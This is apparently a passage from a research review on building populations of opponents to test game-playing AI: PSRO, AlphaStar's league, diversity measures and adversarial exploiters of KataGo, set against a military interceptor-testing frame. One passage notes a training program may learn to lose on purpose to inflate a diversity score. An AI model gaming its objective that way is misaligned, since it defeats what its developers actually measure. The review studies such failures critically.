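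If the two sides have different equipment, as interceptors and bombers do, each side needs its own population. Thirty members per side give 900 pairings, and at 100 runs per pairing, filling the table alone takes 90,000 simulated engagements.

Rock-paper-scissors needs only one population, because both sides have the same moves. The table shows the whole run, starting from rock.

| Population | Solution of the small game | Best response to it | Gain per round |
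|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | Always rock | Paper | 1 |
| Rock, paper | Always paper | Scissors | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | Each one time in three | Any move | 0 |

In the second row, the solution gives rock zero probability. Paper beats rock and ties with itself, so a player who can choose only between the two should always choose paper. The best response to paper is scissors, which completes the population. The solution is then to play all three moves with equal probability. No move gains anything against this mixture, so PSRO stops.

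A developer who had run only one round of training would have stopped with rock and paper, the narrow test population from the first worked example. The results in that example did not show that scissors was missing. The developer could have discovered the gap only by training another best response, which would also have filled it.

The mixture that PSRO trains against also matters. If the developer had used an even mixture of rock and paper in the second row, the best response would have been paper again, which gains 1/2, while scissors breaks even. For the same reason, fictitious play adds paper three times before adding scissors. Solving the small game removes rock from the mixture, leaving only paper, so the next best response is scissors.

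In larger games, though, the equilibrium can be a poor training target. Bighashdel and colleagues report that new members often overfit to it, because it is based on the few strategies found so far. Lanctot and colleagues therefore gave every existing member a minimum probability in the mixture, so that a new policy also trains against members the equilibrium would leave out. In two games where players divide limited forces between battlefields, Balduzzi and colleagues found that training against the equilibrium did about as well as training against an even mixture of members, and both did far better than self-play. A third method, designed to produce more diverse members, did better still.

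### What the convergence guarantee covers

In a game with finitely many strategies, PSRO that trains against the equilibrium will reach a Nash equilibrium of the full game, given enough rounds. Bighashdel and colleagues add the condition that training must have some chance of finding a better response whenever one exists. This always holds if the developer can compute exact best responses.

In practice the developer has only an approximate best response, and a failed search for a better strategy looks the same as convergence. The faulty exploiter from the previous section could play only rock and paper. When the population is rock and paper, the solution to the small game is to always play paper, and the best the exploiter can do is tie. It reports a gain of 0, as it would in the complete game, and PSRO stops. Oliehoek and colleagues call such a result a resource-bounded Nash equilibrium,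 which the survey explains as "with these resources, we did not refute that this is an NE". The guarantee allows for searches that sometimes fail, but only if the developer keeps repeating them, so it does not cover a rule that stops at the first failure.

PSRO can also need many rounds, and in the worst case it has to add every strategy in the game. Bighashdel and colleagues cite a 2024 proof that double oracle, with certain tie-breaking rules, can need exponentially many rounds in games that unfold over time. Each round in a combat simulator is a full training run, so a developer will stop when the budget runs out.

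Even a converged population may be a poor test. If rock-paper-scissors had a fourth move, pass, that tied with everything, PSRO started from pass would stop immediately with a population of one, because no response gains anything against pass. That population would have zero exploitability, but every system would tie with it, including one that always plays rock. Coverage requires members that can beat other systems, but PSRO guarantees only that the population's own mixture is hard to beat.

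### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar used league training, which resembles PSRO but gives agents different roles. Vinyals and colleagues trained three main agents, three main exploiters and six league exploiters across StarCraft's three playable factions. Each agent trained for 44 days on 32 specialised AI processors. The training program periodically saved a frozen copy of an agent as a new player in the league, which had almost 900 players by the end.

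All twelve agents began as copies of networks that the developers had trained to imitate human players, with one network for each faction. The training data was 971,000 recorded games by players in the top 22 percent.

| Agent | Trains against | Saves a frozen copy | Restarts from the imitation network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents (35% of games), all past players (50%), past players it can no longer beat and past main exploiters (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
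| Main exploiter | The current main agents, or often their past versions while it is still losing badly | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
| League exploiter | All past players | After beating every player in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After one copy in four, at random |

Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat, even if those strategies would be easy to beat once a player trained against them. Frozen copies of both kinds join the pool of past players that the main agents train against.

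The training program chose past players by prioritised fictitious self-play, which selects opponents according to the agent's win rate against them. Write w(B) for agent A's win rate against player B. The probability that A's next opponent is B is

f(w(B)) / Σ f(w(C)),

where the sum runs over all candidate players C and f is a weighting function. The default was f(w) = (1 − w)^p, where a larger p concentrates the games on the hardest opponents. A player that the agent always beats gets a weight of 0 and is never chosen.

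Suppose a league has 900 players, and the agent wins 95 percent of its games against each of them except one, an exploiter, against which it wins 10 percent. If the program picked opponents evenly, the agent would meet the exploiter in about one game in 900, and losing to it would barely lower the agent's overall win rate. With p = 2, the exploiter's weight is 0.81, the others' weights add up to about 2.25, and the agent meets the exploiter in about 26 percent of its games.

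Struggling agents used f(w) = w(1 − w) instead, which gives the most weight to evenly matched opponents. In the comparison that used only main agents, replacing the even mixture with prioritised sampling raised the rating from 1,143 to 1,273. A half-and-half mix of prioritised sampling and self-play gave the highest rating, 1,540, and the highest worst-case win rate against past versions, 71 percent.

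Vinyals and colleagues also measured what each kind of exploiter added, using a simplified setting with one map, one faction and 10 billion training steps. The last column compares whole leagues by giving a league's expected result against a rival league when both play their equilibrium mixtures.

| League | Rating of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
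| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

Both kinds of exploiter helped, and the effect on the league as a whole was large. The ratings are weaker evidence than they appear, because the test opponents included 20 main agents and 20 league exploiters from the full AlphaStar league. Some of the gain from adding league exploiters may therefore have come from practice against the same kind of opponent.

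The test set also had 17 strategies the developers had picked by hand, such as an early rush, and trained without exploiters. In the full league, the main agents improved against these held-out strategies over time, while the main exploiters became less successful. Vinyals and colleagues read both trends as signs of growing robustness. But each exploiter had a limited number of steps before its restart, so the exploiters' decline shows that weaknesses became harder to find within that limit.

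On the public game server, AlphaStar was rated above 99.8 percent of ranked human players. It played anonymously, so opponents had little chance to study it. Vinyals and colleagues note that these games do not directly measure how exploitable it would be in repeated play.

### What later leagues changed

Later projects mostly changed the exploiters. *TStarBot-X* (2020), another StarCraft II project, trained its exploiters for at least about 12 hours, then used fixed rules to choose whether each would restart, build on earlier training or continue. It reports a more diverse league and a stronger main agent than its own replica of AlphaStar's method produced. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) proposes a main exploiter that needs less training data. In a simulated football game, *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023) restarted the exploiter in every generation.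 One exploiter concentrated on attack, to probe the main agent's defence, and another concentrated on defence, to probe its attack. Exploiters could also start from different policies.

Some poker leagues instead changed which opponents stay in the pool. AlphaHoldem, a poker program from 2022, kept a fixed number of past versions and replaced the lowest-rated one whenever a new version rated higher. This saves computation but can discard opponents a tester wants, since a policy that beats one system by a wide margin may lose to most others and have a low rating.

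*AlphaExploitem* (Murgoci, Spaan and Oren, 2026) expanded such a league with hand-written players that have typical human faults and a separate store of the agent's own past versions. It also gave the agent a memory of earlier hands. In Leduc poker, the agent won about 1.0 big blinds per hand against the faulty players, compared with about 0.5 for an agent trained in the league alone. It kept its advantage against faulty players it had never met in training. Hiding the memory roughly halved its winnings, so the wider pool of opponents was not the only cause of the advantage. These results show how well the agent exploits weak opponents, not how well it resists strong ones.

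### Learned exploiters against a fixed script

*Learning to Contest* (Savcı, 2026), a single-author preprint, compares training opponents more directly, using a cooperative game. Six agents play for 100 steps. At each step there is one unit of a resource, and every agent either claims it or yields. A lone claimer gets the whole unit. If several agents claim, a fraction c of the unit is lost and they split the rest. If nobody claims, the unit goes to whoever has the least so far. Cooperators try to share fairly, while a defector tries to collect as much as it can.

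Savcı trained one group of cooperators against a fixed script that always claimed, and another in a league built by PSRO, which added a newly trained defector in each of six generations. Savcı then froze the cooperators, trained a fresh defector against them and measured how much the defector took, as a multiple of its fair share. A score of 6 means that a lone defector took everything.

| Fraction lost when agents compete (c) | Trained against the fixed script | Trained in the league |
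|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.90 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 2.03 | 1.36 |
| 0.7 | 2.06 | 1.51 |
| 0.9 | 2.24 | 1.20 |

The league-trained cooperators were less exploitable at every level, and the 95 percent confidence intervals (10 runs for the script, 15 for the league) do not overlap. However, the league cooperators were trained for 7,200 updates and the others for 3,000.

Another experiment suggests that the extra training was not the main cause. Cooperators that trained for 3,000 updates alongside four learning defectors did about as well as the league at c = 0.3 and c = 0.5, the two levels Savcı tested. So did cooperators that trained alongside a single learning defector, although Savcı found that scheme sensitive to the random seed. The league structure therefore added little detectable benefit, and having an opponent that learned seems to have been what mattered.

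The advantage depends on which defector is used in the test. Savcı retrained the league cooperators and tested them against the script that always claims. The script scored 1.28, 1.72, 2.29 and 3.93 as c rose from 0.3 to 0.9, and its score at c = 0.9 was more than three times the trained defector's. According to Savcı, the cooperators' punishment led the trained defector to claim almost nothing until the last quarter of the game, while the script kept claiming regardless.

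Part of the gap may arise because the defector was trained to maximise the amount it collected but scored on its share of what was left after waste. A defector that causes more waste can have a larger share and still collect less. Savcı does not report how the cooperators trained against the fixed script did against that script, so a developer can't tell from the study which training is safer against an opponent that never backs down. The study still gives testers a reason to keep simple scripts in a population alongside learned opponents.

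### What members of a population have in common

Developers build leagues mainly to make their own agents stronger, and their methods make the members resemble each other, partly because the members share a starting point. AlphaStar repeatedly reset its exploiters to the network that imitated human players, and penalized every agent in training for acting differently from that network. The developers needed this because random exploration would almost never discover how to build aircraft and use them well. Without human data, the agent's rating was 149, below the 418 of the easiest built-in opponent. But this starting point means that the league's 900 players all derive from what good human players already did. A military developer who starts from recordings of friendly pilots would similarly fill the population with variations on friendly tactics.

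A shared reward has a similar effect. If every opponent is rewarded only for shooting down the system, none will learn to make it waste its missiles or to delay it while a second force gets through, unless those tactics happen to help shoot it down. Training more opponents with the same reward would not change this. The football exploiters differed because their developers gave them different aims.

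All members also learn in the same simulator, so if it doesn't model radar jamming, no member will jam, however many the developer trains. Limits on what opponents may do also matter. AlphaStar was limited to about as many actions per minute as a human, and when the developers doubled the limit, its rating fell from 1,540 to 1,411. They suggest that the higher limit may have led it to learn fast control of individual units more and diverse strategies less. If that is right, a tester who lets simulated enemies react faster than real ones could get a less varied population as well as a less realistic one.

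Choosing members by strength narrows the population further. At each point in AlphaStar's training, the equilibrium mixture of the league consisted mostly of recent players. One main agent entered the mixture on day 20 and had dropped out five days later, when newer agents dominated it. A tester who took only the members of the final equilibrium would get a few strong, recent players and miss most of the specialists.

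Finally, a league's exploiters specialize in beating that league's own agents. Suppose a developer's main agents play rock too often. Their exploiters will learn to play paper, and the league will fill with paper players. The system from the first worked example, which never plays rock, will beat them all. The exploiters would have exposed a real weakness in the developer's agents, but the league would contain no opponent that exploits that system's weakness to scissors.

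## How is the diversity of a population measured, and does it make a better test?

The members of a league can differ in hundreds of small ways and still share one blind spot, so a tester needs to measure how varied a population is and whether a new opponent adds anything. Game researchers have proposed at least seven measures. They designed most of them to help a training program choose its next member, and some give high scores to populations that would make poor tests. Four describe how much the members differ from one another, and three describe how hard the whole population is to beat.

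### How much the members differ

Effective diversity, which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced, starts from the table of results that PSRO also uses. Write Aᵢⱼ for member i's average result against member j, and pᵢ for the probability that the table's equilibrium gives to member i. Effective diversity is then

d = Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢ pⱼ max(Aᵢⱼ, 0).

The sum counts only wins between members that the equilibrium uses. In a population of rock, paper and scissors, each member has probability 1/3 and three of the nine pairings are wins, so d = 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. If one member beats all the others, the equilibrium contains only that member and d = 0. Garnelo and colleagues count only wins because, they argue, there are far more ways to play badly than to play well. They also extend the measure to games that aren't zero-sum by first subtracting the population's average result from every entry.

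A tester still needs the members that lose to others in the population, though. In a population of rock and paper, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so d = 0, the same as for paper alone. Dropping rock wouldn't change d, but it would remove the only member that can beat a system that always plays scissors.

Perez Nieves, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Behavioural Diversity for Learning in Open-Ended Games*, proposed expected cardinality, which takes every member into account. Each member is represented by its row in the table. Now imagine a lottery that draws a random subset of members, in which a subset's chance grows with the squared volume of the box that its rows span. Two members with identical rows span no volume, so the lottery never draws both. Expected cardinality is the average number of members drawn:

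Σₖ λₖ / (1 + λₖ),

where the λₖ are the eigenvalues of MMᵀ and M is the table. Roughly, each eigenvalue measures how widely the rows spread in one independent direction, and a wide spread adds nearly 1 to the sum. For rock and paper the eigenvalues are 1 and 1, which gives 1. For all three moves they are 3, 3 and 0, which gives 1.5.

Near-copies should add little to this measure. Perez Nieves and colleagues give the example of two players who play rock 99 and 98 percent of the time and scissors otherwise. Exact copies, however, can add a lot. With two rock players and two paper players, the eigenvalues are 4, 4, 0 and 0, and the sum is 1.6, higher than for the complete set of three moves. This happens because copying a member adds a column to the table as well as a row, so every row gets longer. A thousand copies of each would bring the score close to 2, the limit for this table, so a tester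 could raise the score just by copying members.

Behavioural diversity compares what policies do, regardless of results. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2021) represents a policy by its occupancy measure, which records how often each combination of situation and action comes up during play. It defines a new policy's behavioural diversity as a statistical distance between the policy's occupancy measure and that of the current equilibrium mixture. In a game with a single decision, this is the distance between two sets of action probabilities. In longer games the distance cannot feasibly be calculated exactly, so Liu, Jia and colleagues use an indirect signal. They train a network to predict the output of a fixed random network in the situations that existing policies produce, and reward the new policy for reaching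 situations where the prediction is poor.

By this measure, an aircraft that rolls its wings before every shot differs from one that doesn't, even if no engagement ends differently. *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* (Yao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) points out that the comparison also covers only the current mixture. A policy that copies a member outside that mixture can therefore still count as new.

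Response diversity depends only on results, not on behaviour. It is the squared distance from the new member's row of results to the gamescape, which is the set of all mixtures of existing rows. Suppose the population is rock and paper, and each row lists results against rock and then paper. Rock's row is (0, −1) and paper's is (1, 0). The row for scissors is (−1, 1) and the nearest mixture is (0.5, −0.5), so the response diversity of scissors is 4.5.

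Losing can also increase measured diversity. A player who forfeits every round has the row (−1, −1), at squared distance 1 from the nearest existing row, and so counts as a new kind of opponent. Yao and colleagues warn that a program trained to enlarge the gamescape may learn to lose on purpose to get unusual results. Conversely, two members with quite different tactics count as one if they score the same against the opponents in the table.

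Liu and colleagues recommend using behaviour and results together, because a small change in behaviour can produce a very different result, as one wrong turn does in a maze.

### How hard the population is to beat

Relative population performance, which the AlphaStar researchers used to compare leagues, is one population's expected result against another when both play their equilibrium mixtures. Its weakness is that the score depends on the rival population. A population of rock and paper scores +1 against scissors alone, because it always plays rock, but −1/3 against all three moves.

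Even with a strong rival, the measure does not capture how well a population punishes mistakes. Balduzzi and colleagues show this with several sets of rock, paper and scissors players that differ in how decisively they win. Every set can form the game's equilibrium, so any two of them tie. But the most decisive set wins much more from an opponent that only plays rock, so a tester would prefer it.

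Population effectivity removes the rival by allowing the opponent to play anything:

min over all opponents π of max over mixtures α of Σₖ αₖ u(πₖ, π).

A population's effectivity is the result that the best mixture of its members can guarantee. Liu and colleagues introduced it because the usual measure, the exploitability of the payoff table's solution, can be misleading. In their example, player 1 has rock, paper and scissors, and player 2 has only rock. In the table's solution, player 1 always plays paper, which scissors beats, so player 1 looks fully exploitable although its population is complete. The population's effectivity is 0, the best possible value.

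The usual method can also give a population a worse score when it grows. Suppose its only member plays rock and scissors equally often, so the best response, rock, gains 1/2. If a second member joins that always plays rock, it beats the mixed player, so the equilibrium becomes always rock, and paper gains 1 against it. (Liu and colleagues try to show the same effect in their appendix by adding scissors, but the mixed player beats scissors, so their example doesn't work as printed.) Effectivity can't fall when a member joins, because the best mixture can always leave the new member out.

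Population exploitability, which Yao and colleagues defined two years later, is nearly the same quantity with the sign reversed. It is the exploitability of the least exploitable mixture that the members can form, averaged over the two sides. They prove that it is zero exactly when the members can form an equilibrium of the full game. Both papers shorten their measure to "PE", although a higher value is better for effectivity and worse for population exploitability.

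### Five small populations

Rock-paper-scissors is small enough that we can compare these measures with what a tester cares about, which is how much a test can understate a system's weakness. Garnelo and colleagues suggest judging a set of evaluators by the gap between an agent's worst result against them and its worst result against all possible agents. The last column of the table gives the largest such gap for any system.

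| Population | Effective diversity | Expected cardinality | Population exploitability | Largest understatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Rock, paper | 0 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 1/3 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Two rocks, two papers | 0 | 1.6 | 1/3 | 1 |
| One player who mixes all three evenly | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When tested against rock alone, a system that always plays paper gains 1. It loses 1 to scissors, so the test understates its weakness by 2. When tested against rock and paper, the system from the first worked example gains 1/3 but can lose 2/3, so the test understates its weakness by 1.

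Effective diversity can't distinguish the first two populations, although the second is a much better test. Expected cardinality ranks the duplicated population above the complete one. Population exploitability puts the first three in the right order, and adding copies doesn't change it. But it gives a perfect score to a single player who mixes evenly, even though every system ties with that player.

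### What a population exploitability of one third means

The 1/3 in the second row is the most that any system can gain per round, on average, against the hardest mixture of rock and paper a tester can send. That mixture is rock one time in three and paper two times in three. Against it, a system that plays rock loses 2/3 per round, and one that plays paper or scissors gains 1/3.

Now reverse the order. The system commits to its policy, and the tester then picks whichever member is worst for it. John von Neumann's minimax theorem states that the order makes no difference when both sides can mix:

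min over mixtures σ of max over systems π of u(π, σ) = max over systems π of min over members m of u(π, m).

The left side is 1/3, so the right side must be too. Therefore, a single system exists that gains at least 1/3 against every member. It plays paper two times in three and scissors one time in three, but we can conclude that such a system exists without finding it first.

The argument holds for larger games. If the population's exploitability on the enemy's side is ε, some system scores ε above the game value against every member. But no system can guarantee more than the game value against all opponents, so the test overrates that system by at least ε. Zero population exploitability is therefore necessary for full coverage. The test's largest error can exceed ε, since the test with rock and paper can be wrong by 1, three times its population exploitability.

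A military tester would need the figure for the enemy's population alone. In a test of interceptors against bombers, only the bomber population matters, but Yao and colleagues average the two sides. An average of 0.1 could come entirely from a poor interceptor population or entirely from a poor bomber population. Separating the two contributions requires the game value, which the tester doesn't know.

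### Why zero is not enough

The pass move in the previous section's example showed that a population with zero exploitability can miss a weakness completely. Such a population can also find a weakness but understate it. Perez Nieves and colleagues discuss a game, from earlier work by McAleer and colleagues, that adds a fourth move to rock-paper-scissors. The fourth move gains 0.4 against each of the other three. A population that contains only this move has zero exploitability, because no response gains anything against it. A system that always plays rock would lose 0.4 per round against this population, but 1 per round against an opponent playing paper. The test detects the weakness but measures less than half of it. If the fourth move gained only 0.01, a few hundred simulated engagements probably wouldn't show any weakness.

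Balduzzi and colleagues likewise say that finding a population that contains the equilibrium is necessary but not sufficient for solving a game.

The four-move game also shows that effective diversity can fall when a population improves. Rock, paper and scissors together have an effective diversity of 1/3 and a population exploitability of 2/5. Adding the fourth move, which beats the other three, leaves only that move in the equilibrium. Population exploitability then improves to 0, but effective diversity also falls to 0.

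Rectified PSRO, a training method built on effective diversity, can miss the fourth move. Each new policy trains against the members that its parent beats or ties with, and its losses don't count. The rock player therefore trains against rock and scissors in equal parts. Rock already gains 1 in total against those two, while the fourth move gains only 4/5, so training never switches to it. Plain PSRO finds the fourth move because it trains against the even mixture of all three moves, where the fourth move gains 2/5 and the others gain nothing.

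### Does rewarding diversity help?

Several research groups have added a diversity measure to the reward in PSRO, so that each new member is rewarded for being different as well as for winning. Perez Nieves and colleagues added expected cardinality and tested the method on result tables from 28 real games. The largest experiment they describe in detail used a table of 888 policies from AlphaStar's training, where each move is a choice of policy. Their method approached zero exploitability with fewer than 50 members, while the other methods levelled off at higher values. They report near-zero exploitability in almost all 28 games and think the other methods kept rediscovering strategies they already had.

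This is good evidence that a small, well-chosen population can stand in for a large one. Using 50 opponents instead of 888 would save a lot of time for a tester with a slow simulator. But every opponent in the experiment is one of the 888 policies or a mixture of them. Zero exploitability here means that none of these policies can beat the population, but a tactic that AlphaStar's training never produced could still beat it.

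Liu and colleagues compared several rewards in a simpler game. Nine hills stand in a ring on a flat surface, and each player picks a point. Standing near a hill means playing that hill's strategy, and each strategy beats four of the others and loses to the other four. A good player has to combine all nine. The table gives the results after 50 rounds of training, averaged over five runs. Liu and colleagues define exploitability as a sum over both players, but most of the figures are so close to the negative of effectivity that they appear to be per player.

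| Training method | Exploitability of the equilibrium mixture | Population effectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PSRO | 0.547 | −0.546 |
| Rectified PSRO (effective diversity) | 0.549 | −0.546 |
| Pipeline PSRO, no diversity reward | 0.132 | −0.125 |
| PSRO with expected cardinality | 0.132 | −0.123 |
| Pipeline PSRO with response diversity | 0.138 | −0.124 |
| Pipeline PSRO with behavioural diversity | 0.411 | −0.126 |
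| Pipeline PSRO with both | 0.133 | −0.122 |

Almost all of the improvement over plain PSRO came from switching to Pipeline PSRO, a variant designed to train several new members at once. Adding both diversity rewards raised effectivity from −0.125 to −0.122, a tiny but consistent gain, and didn't lower exploitability. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think these rewards make a population much harder to beat, although the paper's abstract credits the combined method with the lowest exploitability.

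With behavioural diversity alone, the equilibrium mixture became three times as exploitable, but effectivity hardly changed. The population therefore still contained members that could form a good mixture, although the equilibrium of its own payoff table was a worse one. This would matter to a developer who wants to deploy the equilibrium mixture, but much less to a tester who runs every member against the system in turn.

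The weight of the reward also matters. In two series of runs with different weights, the heaviest weight gave an exploitability of 0.63 in one series, where the best result was 0.15, and 0.31 in the other, where the best was 0.14. Liu and colleagues chose their weights by extensive tuning, which would hardly be practical for a test programme with a slow simulator.

They also tried the method in a simulated football game with 11 players a side. They considered exploitability too hard to estimate there, because a trained best response might be quite inaccurate, so they compared goal differences against the game's built-in players instead. The combined method did best, and its final policy also won 78 percent of its games against plain PSRO's. Both results are against particular opponents, so they don't show whether the more diverse population left fewer weaknesses uncovered.

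### More varied results, but no closer to equilibrium

Yao and colleagues challenged the reasoning behind most of these rewards. They prove that enlarging a population's gamescape, which expected cardinality and response diversity both encourage, does not always lower population exploitability. In their counterexample, one side has only rock, paper and scissors, while the other also has an improved version of each move. An improved move beats the ordinary version of the same move instead of tying with it.

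The first side's population holds scissors, improved rock and improved paper. The developer knows how they do against rock, against paper and against an even mixture of the two, and can add one of two candidates:

- Improved scissors scores exactly the same as ordinary scissors against these three opponents, so it adds nothing to the gamescape.
- A player who alternates at random between ordinary and improved rock has a row of results that no mixture of the others can produce, so it enlarges the gamescape.

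A program that maximises the gamescape picks the second candidate. Against all of the other side's moves, however, the population could already guarantee 1/5 per round, and adding the second candidate does not change that. Adding improved scissors would raise it to 1/3. This gain did not appear in the table because improved scissors differs from ordinary scissors only when the opponent plays scissors, and none of the opponents in the table did. The measure includes only differences that appear against the chosen opponents, which was also the problem with the rock-and-paper test at the start.

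Their own reward measures how differently the new policy behaves from the nearest mixture of existing members, as the average difference in action probabilities. They prove that if each training run finds the best possible policy under this reward, population exploitability falls every round until it reaches zero. The proof doesn't cover what they ran, because they estimate the nearest mixture by sampling and their training runs don't find the best possible policy.

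The new method still reached lower exploitability than the alternatives in the AlphaStar table and in Leduc poker. In an eight-card version of Goofspiel, too large for exact calculation, its agents won 58 percent of games against plain PSRO's, 63 percent against Pipeline PSRO's and 64 percent against rectified PSRO's. Plain PSRO beat rectified PSRO 61 percent of the time, although rectified PSRO had beaten plain PSRO in the two battlefield games in which Balduzzi and colleagues introduced it. The best way to reward diversity may therefore depend heavily on the game. Yao and colleagues found that the best weight for their reward also varies from game to game, and they offer no rule for choosing it.

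The three studies examined whether diversity helps a population play well. None was designed to find weaknesses in a system under test, and a population's ability to play well is necessary but not sufficient for coverage.

### Populations that look strong because the search was weak

In a large game, population exploitability is estimated by a search, so a weak search makes the population look less exploitable than it is. Liu and colleagues measured this effect in the game with nine hills. They froze each population and built an opposing population against it over 30 rounds, varying only the number of training steps for each new opponent.

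| Training steps per new opponent | Effectivity of plain PSRO | Effectivity of Pipeline PSRO |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | −0.02 | +0.40 |
| 10 | −0.13 | +0.29 |
| 15 | −0.31 | +0.11 |
| 20 | −0.49 | −0.07 |
| 25 | −0.55 | −0.13 |

The plain PSRO population looks almost unbeatable with five steps but loses by more than half a point with 25. Pipeline PSRO goes from a comfortable win to a loss over the same increase.

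Positive effectivities such as +0.40 must mean that the search was too weak. The game is symmetric, so its value is 0, and no population can guarantee itself more than that. A tester who doesn't know the game's value can't make this check, but could repeat the measurement with more training, as Liu and colleagues did, and distrust the figure as long as it keeps falling.

A training run can also appear to have converged when every member of the population has learned only the basics, because a new member trained for the same short time will gain little against the mixture. Liu, Marris and colleagues (2022), in *NeuPL*, explain why this is common. Developers can't easily tell whether a policy has reached the best response or is only temporarily stuck, so they stop training on a fixed schedule and add the under-trained policy to the population. Each new policy also has to relearn basic skills,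 such as how to move, against opponents that are already good at them.

Their remedy, neural population learning (NeuPL), stores the whole population in one network. An extra input specifies which mixture of members the network should respond to, and changing that input changes the policy. All the members keep training for the whole run, so none is stuck at the level it had reached when a schedule ended its training, and members can use skills that others learn. The researchers report that NeuPL discovered ways to exploit strong opponents that comparable methods could not find.

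In the version based on PSRO, the developer sets only a maximum number of members. The program adds a new training target when the latest member is part of the equilibrium of the members so far. In rock-paper-scissors, the first three members settled on the three pure moves, and the last trained against a mixture of them. The result depends on the starting point. In a related experiment, the researchers deliberately started from a player who favoured rock, and they note that no later member could have improved on the even mixture if they had started from that.

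A population that stops growing has not necessarily exhausted the game's strategies, so the number of distinct members is an unreliable measure of coverage. It shows only that this network, with this training, found no more strategies that entered the equilibrium. An opponent that beats one system and loses to all others never enters it. The members may also have common blind spots because they share a network, and an error in how the network represents a situation could mislead all of them.

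### Who decides what counts as different

Testers could also search for variety directly with quality-diversity methods, which come from evolutionary computing and look for many solutions that are both good and different from each other. Perez Nieves and colleagues list MAP-Elites as a standard example. In MAP-Elites, the user picks a few features of behaviour, called descriptors, and divides their values into a grid. The program then makes random changes to existing solutions and keeps the best one found for each cell. If the best solution is the one that does the most damage to the system under test, the result is a map of different ways to beat it. Such a search doesn't need a table of opponents or an equilibrium, and it keeps specialists that effective diversity would ignore.

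The drawback is that a person chooses the descriptors. Yao and colleagues observe that researchers often craft the diversity measure by hand for each task, and Perez Nieves and colleagues say much the same. This choice determines which opponents the search treats as different. Suppose someone testing interceptors describes each raid by its altitude (low, medium or high) and its size (small, medium or large), which gives nine cells. Two small, low raids might both get through, one by releasing decoys and the other by flying behind hills. Because they share a cell, the program keeps only the more damaging one, and the tester reports one weakness where there are two. If the tester had used the number of decoys as a descriptor, both would have appeared. With thirty altitude bands instead of three, the raid behind the hills, flown at slightly different altitudes, might fill ten cells and look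 like ten weaknesses.

A successful, admissible raid is evidence of a weakness regardless of who drew the grid. The number of weaknesses and the share of cells with a successful raid depend on the grid, so a tester can't compare them between programmes that used different descriptors. An empty cell is even weaker evidence, because the search may not have spent long enough there.

Every diversity measure in this section involves a similar choice, even when nobody calls it a descriptor. Response diversity and expected cardinality depend on which opponents are in the table. Behavioural measures depend on what the simulator records as a situation and an action, so if it has no action for releasing decoys, no measure will show that a population never releases them. When choosing descriptors, a developer who knows the system will tend to pick features the design already handles, such as altitude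 and speed, while an independent tester might pick features the developer never considered. Running the same search with two sets of descriptors, chosen by people who haven't seen each other's lists, would show how many of the weaknesses found depend on the choice.

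## What happens when a strong system meets an opponent trained to beat it?

A varied population of opponents helps a tester only if some of them would beat the system. A tester can check whether the population is missing such opponents by training a new one directly against the system and seeing whether it wins where the existing ones lost. Researchers have done this to some of the strongest game-playing programs, and the new opponents often won by a wide margin even though they played badly by ordinary standards.

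Adam Gleave and colleagues tested this in 2020 on simulated humanoid robots that had learned to compete through self-play. They froze one robot and trained an exploiter, which they called an adversarial policy, only to beat it. The exploiter could move its own body but couldn't tamper with the frozen robot's inputs. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) explain in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that in such environments an exploiter can often win by causing small changes in its victim's actions. But the robots performed below human level, so a more capable system might not have had the same problem.

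### An exploiter for KataGo

Wang and colleagues therefore attacked KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Like AlphaZero, KataGo uses a neural network trained through self-play to guide a search before each move. Researchers measure this search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program examines per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays like a weak professional when it doesn't search, and better than any human when it uses more than about 128 visits.

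The exploiter had gray-box access, so it could query KataGo's network about any position. In the games, it could only place stones or pass.

The training method resembles approximate best response. The exploiter plays a frozen KataGo and learns only from its own moves. When it looks ahead, it predicts KataGo's replies by sampling from KataGo's network. Its own network has about 1 million parameters, compared with KataGo's 47 million.

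Wang and colleagues started this network from random parameters, so at first it would have lost almost every game to the full program. The same difficulty may have defeated the chess attack described earlier. To let the exploiter learn something even from lost games, they had its network predict details such as which player will own each point on the board, as KataGo's does. They also gave the exploiter a curriculum of 28 increasingly strong opponents. It first played an early version of KataGo without search, then later versions, and then the final version with more and more search, up to 131,072 visits. The exploiter advanced when it won more than half of its games, or more than 75 percent in the later stages.

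### A trick with passing, and the repair that opened another hole

Wang and colleagues' first exploiter trained only against versions of KataGo without search, and it won 1,047 of 1,048 games against the latest of these. It built territory in one corner and left scattered stones elsewhere. KataGo estimated that it was far ahead and passed, and the exploiter then passed too, which ended the game. Under the computer scoring rules, the scattered stones kept KataGo's territory from counting.

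This resembles the exploit that beat the AlphaZero replica and raises the same question of whether it is admissible. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on these rules and that they had configured it to use them. The trick also stopped working once KataGo used 32 visits.

They then added a rule that forbade KataGo to pass until passing could no longer affect the result. The exploiter lost all 1,000 games against this version, which was almost as strong as the original in normal play. But the rule created a new weakness in positions where neither player wants to move because whoever moves first loses stones. The right choice there is to pass, which the repaired KataGo couldn't do. Another exploiter learned to set up such positions and consistently beat the repaired version, though it lost to the unrepaired one.

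### Capturing a ring of stones

Wang and colleagues then trained a new exploiter from random parameters against the repaired KataGo. It found a different method, which they call the cyclic attack. The exploiter places a small group of stones and lures KataGo into surrounding them with a ring. It then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. KataGo could prevent this by capturing the small group first, as an amateur would. But it typically predicts a win with over 99 percent confidence for most of the game, often until one move before it loses the ring.

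The attack also worked against KataGo without the passing rule, and against far more search than KataGo needs to beat any human.

| KataGo's search per move | Passing rule | Games | Exploiter's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
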